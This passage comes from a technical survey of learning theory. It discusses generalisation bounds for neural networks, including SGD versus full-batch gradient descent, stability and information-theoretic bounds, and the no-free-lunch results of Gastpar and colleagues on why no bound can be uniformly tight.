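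Idan Amir, Tomer Koren and Roi Livni (2021) found a sharper contrast, between SGD and gradient descent on the full training set. SGD needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected loss. They constructed convex problems on which full-batch gradient descent, with the same number of steps, can overfit so badly that its generalisation gap does not shrink as $n$ grows. On these problems, full-batch gradient descent needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to match SGD, which for $\varepsilon=0.01$ means 100 million instead of 10,000. Regularising the training loss essentially does not help.

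These problems require non-smooth losses. For smooth convex losses, the argument of Hardt and colleagues also covers full-batch gradient descent, because the one example that differs between the two training sets has a weight of only $1/n$ in every step. The constructions are also worst cases. In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent hardly changed the compression bounds. The constructions prove that a theory of learning cannot always ignore the training method, but they do not show whether the method matters for image classification.

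### Where information bounds fail

Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues proved in 2023 that information-theoretic bounds, including those based on mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayes, cannot give the best possible rate for gradient descent on the same convex problems, although stability bounds can. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not fix this. Livni showed in the same year that, for some problems, any method that comes close to the best expected loss must return weights whose mutual information with the sample grows with the dimension. The mutual-information bound therefore grows with the dimension too, while the true generalisation gap of SGD does not.

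A likely reason, given by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, is that the usual measures of information compare probabilities and ignore distances between weight vectors. Two weight vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place can reveal which example was in the training set, even though they make the same predictions. Uniform stability ignores such differences because they barely affect the loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues develop bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the weight vectors are. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure predictions instead of weights, which also discards information that has no effect.

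### Recent theories of gradient descent

Newer work has extended the kernel approach to deep networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a wide, fully connected network trained by gradient descent or SGD makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method. It therefore inherits that method's error rate. The expected squared error exceeds the best possible by an amount of the order of

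$$n^{-2r/(2r+s)},$$

where $r$ measures how smooth the true function is and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's functions are. No method can achieve a better rate for all problems with the same $r$ and $s$.

The theorem covers regression with the squared loss and smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU. The output layer stays fixed, and the starting weights come in matched pairs so that the network initially outputs zero. The table compares the theorem's requirements with those of Arora and colleagues for 10,000 examples, with $r=1/2$ and $s=1$, and omits constants and logarithms.

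| Result | Network | Units per hidden layer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | two-layer, ReLU | at least $10^{24}$ | gradient descent, step size at most about $10^{-8}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep, smooth activation | $10^{10}$ times the number of inputs | about 100 steps of gradient descent |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep, smooth activation | $10^{12}$ times the number of inputs | about 10,000 steps of SGD, step size about 0.01 |

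The constants that Zhou and colleagues omit grow exponentially with depth. The newer result greatly reduces the required width, but it still requires networks far wider than practical ones, which have hundreds or thousands of units per layer. It also gives only rates, not a numerical bound for any particular network. Networks this wide do hardly any feature learning, which is a large part of what ordinary networks do.

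In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) allow the kernel to change during training. They prove that training errors in directions that training never moves cannot affect predictions on new inputs. They also show that, under the squared loss, changes in a network's test predictions are an exact linear function of changes in its training predictions. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

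Computing that linear function requires the whole path of training and the test inputs, so it describes a training run afterwards and gives no guarantee beforehand. The first result helps only with label noise that the network has not fitted, because a network that fits every noisy label has no error left in those harmless directions. Litman and Guo argue that SGD accumulates the noise it does fit more slowly than real patterns, but their proof assumes a form of stability and so does not explain where that stability comes from.

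Stability cannot explain every case either. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) tracks the difference between two runs, recording how much each step amplifies the existing difference and how much it adds. If the total stays small, the model generalises. But in linear regression with benign overfitting, replacing one example can change some predictions considerably while the population loss stays close to the best possible. A worst-case measure includes these changes even though they occur in directions that matter little for new data.

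Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, consider the assumptions behind most procedure-based bounds too strong and drop the procedure again. They assume only that a two-layer network nearly minimises the cross-entropy loss on its training data, with all weights between −1 and 1. Suppose a network with $W_0$ hidden units can classify all data correctly with a margin of at least $c$. A network with $W$ units has room for $W/W_0$ copies of it, whose outputs add up to a margin of about $cW/W_0$. Any network that nearly minimises the loss must then have large margins on most training examples. For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the population error is at most of the order of

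$$\frac{W_0}{cW}+\frac{d\,(W_0+c)\sqrt{\ln(4d)}}{c\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Unlike most bounds, this one improves as the network gets wider, and it holds for any method that reaches a low enough loss. It avoids the failures from convex optimisation because the limit on the weights and the assumption about the data rule out bad minimisers once $W$ and $n$ are large. But it is no closer to practice, because for images the size of MNIST digits, with $W_0=10$ and $c=1$, the middle term needs about 600 million examples to fall below 1, even if the unknown constant is 1.

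## Whether one bound can be tight for every task

Every bound described so far is loose for some networks that predict well. Gastpar and colleagues showed in 2023 that better proofs cannot remove all of this looseness. If a class of models is rich enough compared with the training set, no formula based on the class, the training set and the learned model can be tight for every training method and every task.

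### Valid bounds and tight bounds

A bound is valid if it holds with the stated confidence, and a valid bound is tight if it is close to the population error. For example, "the error is at most 100%" is always valid, but it is tight only for a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

Theorists sometimes use "tight" differently. Liu and Lu call their lower bound for stable methods tight because it nearly matches the best known upper bound, even though that upper bound may be far above the generalisation gap of a particular network.

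Gastpar and colleagues ask whether a bound's value can be close to the population error in every case. Let $C(h,S)$ be the amount that a bound adds to the training error. They call the bound uniformly tight, with accuracy $\epsilon$, if with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\hat R(h)+C(h,S)-\epsilon\le R(h)\le\hat R(h)+C(h,S)$$

for every training method and every realisable distribution, where $h$ is the hypothesis that the method returns for $S$. A distribution is realisable if some member of the class labels everything correctly. A bound that fails this test on realisable distributions also fails it on distributions in general.

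Their proofs use a closely related idea. A class is estimable with accuracy $\epsilon$ if there is a function $E(h,S)$ such that

$$|E(h,S)-R(h)|<\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, again for every method and every realisable distribution. The value of a uniformly tight bound is such an estimate. Conversely, adding $\epsilon$ to an estimate turns it into a bound that is at most $2\epsilon$ too high. If a class is not estimable, it therefore has no uniformly tight bound.

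The function $E$ may use the hypothesis and the training set in any way, for example by computing norms, margins, sharpness or file size, but it may not use held-out data or information about the training method.

### No free lunch

The argument builds on the no-free-lunch theorem. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all possible two-class problems. Averaging over all problems amounts to labelling each input by a coin flip, so the training labels carry no information about the labels of unseen examples. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which needs no average, every learner has a task on which it probably does badly although another learner does well.

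Gastpar and colleagues define overparameterisation by this kind of failure rather than by the number of weights. They start with a class and a finite collection of realisable distributions, which we can think of as tasks. We draw a task at random from the collection and give the learner $n$ examples. The setting is $(\alpha,\beta,n)$-overparameterised if no learner achieves an error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.

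Suppose the class shatters $d$ inputs and the collection contains all $2^d$ ways of labelling them. A learner that has seen $m$ of these inputs can only guess the labels of the other $d-m$, so its average error is at least $(d-m)/(2d)$. The setting is therefore overparameterised when there are few examples.

A VC dimension much larger than $n$ always leads to such a setting, and having far more weights than examples does so for many networks. But counting weights can mislead, because a stack of linear layers with no activation function between them may have many more weights than a single linear layer and still compute the same functions. The new definition avoids this problem, but it makes overparameterisation depend on the chosen tasks as well as on the network.

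### Lucky learners and guessing learners

The first theorem concerns a class with a large VC dimension $d$ and training sets of at most $d/2$ examples. No estimate is then accurate to within about

$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

for every method and every distribution. This is 1/8 when $n=d/2$, and it approaches 1/4 when $n$ is much smaller than $d$.

The proof can be illustrated with 60,000 photographs and a network that can divide them into two classes in every possible way. Coin flips determine the true labels, and both training and test examples are drawn at random from the same photographs. After 30,000 draws, the training set contains about 23,600 different photographs, because some come up more than once.

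1. A lucky learner happens to prefer the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the training set, which it always does. Its error is zero.
2. A guessing learner returns a random labelling from all those that fit. It gets about half of the 36,400 unseen photographs wrong, so its error is about 30%.
3. Given the training set, every labelling that fits is equally likely to be the true one. The combination of training set and returned labelling therefore has the same probability distribution for both learners.
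4. An estimate depends only on that combination, so its values have the same distribution in both cases. It can't usually be close to 0 for the lucky learner and also usually close to 30% for the guessing one.

A constant estimate of 15% is about 15 points off for both. The formula gives a slightly lower figure, 1/8, because it treats all 30,000 draws as different photographs.

A valid bound is rarely below the true error, so it must be at least about 30% in nearly every run of the guessing learner. The same combinations occur equally often with the lucky learner, so the bound is also at least about 30% in nearly all of that learner's runs, even though the error there is zero.

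A bound that holds for every training method has to cover methods that happen to suit the task. That includes the lucky learner, even though someone has to build the answer into it. A convolutional network trained on photographs is a mild example, since its designers chose an architecture that suits images.

Another argument in the paper, which may be more intuitive, reaches a similar conclusion for a single learner and task. Suppose we had a valid bound that was small for the true labelling of every task. We could search through all hypotheses that fit the training set and return the one with the smallest bound. The true labelling is among the candidates, so the chosen hypothesis would have a bound at least as small, and so a small error. This learner would succeed on every task, which is impossible in an overparameterised setting. For some tasks, the bound must therefore be large even for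 a hypothesis that makes no mistakes.

Gastpar and colleagues also give an example with margins. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a plane through the centre separates the two classes, and the learner returns exactly that plane. This classifier makes no mistakes, but some training points lie very close to the plane, so a bound that depends on the smallest margin is large.

They argue that the theorem applies to VC and Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, sharpness measures and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. The theorem could help explain why Jiang and colleagues found so many bounds loose, but it does not prove that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset.

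The theorem also doesn't apply to models with too little capacity for their data, such as networks with 4-bit weights and 20 training examples per weight. In a two-class problem, $N$ such weights give a VC dimension of at most $4N$. The number of training examples, $20N$, is then at least five times the VC dimension, while the theorem requires it to be at most half the VC dimension. This is consistent with the finite-class bound being informative for language models of that kind.

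### When the estimate may use the training method

Knowing the training method can make population error easy to estimate. For example, if a method ignores the data and always returns the same hypothesis, the training error is a good estimate of the population error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the estimate can use both the training set and a complete description of the method.

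Their second theorem divides the tasks into two groups. Suppose a learner does well on the first group, but training sets from the two groups often look the same. Given such a training set, the learner returns a hypothesis that suits the first group but may be badly wrong if the task came from the second. The training set and the method are the same whichever group the task came from, so any estimate based only on them is also the same.

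For two groups of equal size, the theorem uses these quantities:

- On the first group, the learner has an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- On the two groups together, no learner achieves an error below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$.
- The overlap $\gamma$ is 1 if training sets from the two groups have the same distribution and 0 if one can always tell them apart.

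Any estimate is then off by at least $(\alpha-\epsilon)/2$ with probability at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}+\beta-\delta-\frac12.$$

If the learner always succeeds on the first group and always fails on the second, and the overlap is complete, then $\beta=1/2$ and $\delta=0$. The formula gives 1/2, so no estimate is better than a coin flip.

The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues requires overlapping groups, so their conclusion that "an algorithm cannot perform well and be certain of it when it does" is too strong as a general statement. A method that always returns the same hypothesis does well on one task, but that hypothesis would rarely fit every example in a training set from another task. The overlap is then almost zero, and the theorem places no limit on the estimate.

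The result is still broader in one respect than Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which rules out only bounds based on uniform convergence. The result covers every formula that uses the method and the training set, including stability bounds that are supposed to be tight for all distributions.

### Parity functions

A parity function counts the ones in a fixed subset of the input's bits and outputs 1 if the count is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the true function and the learned function are both parities, the learned function's error is therefore either 0 or 1/2.

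Suppose the inputs have three bits, and the learner prefers parities that ignore the first bit. It receives two training examples, 110 with label 1 and 101 with label 0. Exactly two parity functions fit them. One outputs the second bit, and the other outputs the parity of the first and third bits.

| Input | Training label | Second bit | Parity of first and third bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
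| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | – | 1 | 0 |

The learner returns the second bit. Its error is 0 if that is the true function and 1/2 if the other function is. The training set and the returned function are the same in both cases, so even someone who knows exactly how the learner works can't tell which error it has. The safest estimate is 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 either way.

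With longer inputs, the training set sometimes identifies the correct parity. With $d$ bits and $d$ random examples, for large $d$, about 29% of training sets fit only one parity. In another 32% of cases, several parities fit and the learner picks the right one by luck, and in the remaining 39% it picks a wrong one. The best policy is to estimate 0 when only one parity fits and 1/2 otherwise, which fails in the 32% of cases where the learner is right by luck. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for deterministic learners of this type and between 6 and $d$ examples, every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 32%. For learners that may use random numbers, and fewer than $d$ examples, they prove that this probability is at least 14%.

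The result is stronger with more labels. Suppose each input is a list of integers from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of them modulo 11. Two functions with different weights disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learner's error is either 0 or about 0.91. Any estimate of that error then misses by at least 0.45 with probability above 40%. Guessing 0 or 0.91 by coin flip would be wrong half the time, so even the best estimate is only slightly better than chance. Gastpar and colleagues compare the 11 labels to the 10 in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

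These problems have little in common with image classification beyond the number of labels. Changing a single bit that a parity function counts always reverses the label, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph rarely changes its label. Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks provably learn suitable sets of parities with SGD. Gastpar and colleagues claim only that the theorem is relevant to at least some networks.

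### Which methods have tight bounds

In the sequel *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) replace parities with a much more general condition. They fix a collection of tasks and measure how often an estimate is accurate for a task drawn at random from that collection. A learner is biased towards a set of functions $F$ if it returns a member of $F$ whenever one fits the training set.

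If a class has a sufficiently large VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, there is provably a set $F$ and a collection of tasks such that, for every learner biased towards $F$, no estimate of its error is accurate to within 1/4 with probability greater than 5/6.

A companion result shows that $F$ is such a set if it contains roughly $2^n$ functions, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs. A wrong function then fits all $n$ examples with probability of about $2^{-n}$, so on average about one wrong function fits them all, as the true one does. As in the parity example, the learner often can't tell from the training set which function is the true one.

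The theorem's limit of $\sqrt d/10$ training examples is restrictive. Even if the network with three hidden layers of 512 units had a VC dimension of 116 million, the highest value the known bound allows, the theorem would cover at most about 1,080 examples. Covering the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would require a VC dimension of at least 250 billion. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ examples. The theorem also does not show that SGD on ordinary networks is biased towards a troublesome set.

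The sequel also shows that if, on a collection of tasks, the loss of a learner's model changes little when we remove several training examples, then a tight bound does exist for that learner and those tasks. To see why, suppose we train on all but 5,000 examples and test on those 5,000. With 95% confidence, the test error is within about 2 percentage points of that model's population error. The model trained on the whole set has nearly the same population error, because removing the 5,000 examples changes the loss little. This kind of bound lets us train the final model on every example, but its value still comes from held-out data, as in a test-set bound.

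Gastpar and colleagues connect both results to how much a learner's loss can still vary once the training set is known. This variation is small for a stable learner. In the three-bit example, the loss is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4, the same as the unavoidable error of the estimate.

It is harder to tell which real networks are stable enough. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies this for networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, and relates their stability to the stability of a smaller network they contain. Katende points out that no sharp theorem yet separates the cases where stability explains generalisation from those where it cannot.

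### What the theorems imply for a bound that is small

Gastpar and colleagues accept that uniform tightness may not be important in practice, and that it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a given trained model. They advise stating either the distributions for which a bound should be tight or the assumptions about the learner that make it tight.

A small valid bound must be close to the true error, because an error rate can't be negative. For example, Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound of 11.6% for MNIST is at most 11.6 percentage points above the true error. The theorems don't weaken this guarantee. They concern large bounds, where a large value may mean either that the model is bad or that the bound is loose.

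They do imply that the same formula must be loose for a huge number of other tasks. Networks with short descriptions can produce only a tiny share of the possible labellings of 60,000 photographs. For nearly all the others, a learner that happened to choose the correct labelling would make no mistakes, but that labelling would have no short description, so the learner's compression bound would be vacuous.

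Gastpar and colleagues apply their argument to the 16.1% bound that Dziugaite and Roy obtained for a two-class version of MNIST. In their view, this number relies on unstated assumptions, such as that SGD finds a flat solution close to its starting weights. The bound's size does depend on whether such assumptions hold, but the bound is valid without them, and the calculation itself shows that it is small. The assumptions matter for predicting whether the bound will also be small on the next dataset, or for explaining why it was small on this one.

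Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds that use both the method and the distribution, but these do not yet meet that need. They acknowledge that when researchers can calculate such bounds tightly, the bounds do not show which properties of the method and the data made learning succeed. They compare the bounds to a validation set, which has the same limitation.

### Real data are structured

Both the no-free-lunch theorem and the first theorem of Gastpar and colleagues give equal weight to every possible labelling. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that real tasks are nothing like a random sample of labellings, because real labellings are highly compressible while nearly all possible ones are incompressible.

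They make this precise with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels of $n$ examples in $C$ classes are random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ has a training loss, in nats, of at least

$$\ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\log(1/\delta)+c\right),$$

where $K(p)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the classifier, and $c$ is a small constant. For 60,000 examples in ten classes and a 5,000-bit classifier, this is about 2.24 nats, while guessing gives 2.30. A small model can hardly fit random labels at all.

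A trained network also provides evidence that real labels differ from random ones. Given the inputs, we can store the labels using a code based on the network's predictions, together with a description of the network. If a 5,000-bit network has an average training loss of 0.3 nats, storing 60,000 labels this way takes about 31,000 bits, compared with 199,000 to list them directly. The probability that random labels would have a description that short is about $2^{-168{,}000}$. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a set of tabular datasets in this way.

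They also tested whether the same preference for simplicity suits very different tasks. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Such networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for these data, but the compression bounds were still close to the test errors. Part of this agreement may come from the compressed networks' training errors, as Zhang and Louis found for image datasets.

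This work suggests that distributions whose labels have a short description could go on the list of natural distributions that Gastpar and colleagues ask for. Under their definition, a setting is not overparameterised if the collection contains only tasks that some network learns well, however many weights the network has. In the sequel, they point out that an accurate learner for a whole collection makes tight bounds possible for every other learner. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can estimate any model's error by how often it disagrees with the accurate learner's model.

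A structured function's description also has to be short compared with the number of training examples, not just the number of possible inputs. Parity functions have structure, and a parity of 1,000 bits has a description of 1,000 bits, which is tiny compared with a list of its outputs on all $2^{1{,}000}$ inputs. Yet the theorem on parities applies to any training set with fewer than 1,000 examples. The compression bound is also vacuous for these training sets, since its penalty with 999 examples is about 0.59 and guessing has an error of 0.5. With 100,000 examples, the penalty falls to about 0.06.

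A single bound can still serve many kinds of task. We can fix many priors in advance, each suited to different data, and use whichever gives the smallest bound after training. Dividing $\delta$ among 100 million priors adds only $\ln 10^8\approx 18.4$ to the numerator of the prior-weighted bound. With 60,000 examples and a 5,000-bit description, the penalty rises from 0.1700 to 0.1705. Goldblum and colleagues similarly calculate that choosing among 100 million models with a validation set of 20,000 examples carries little risk of overfitting. Covering every labelling of 60,000 photographs equally well would instead add about 41,600 to the numerator, which alone would make the penalty 0.59.
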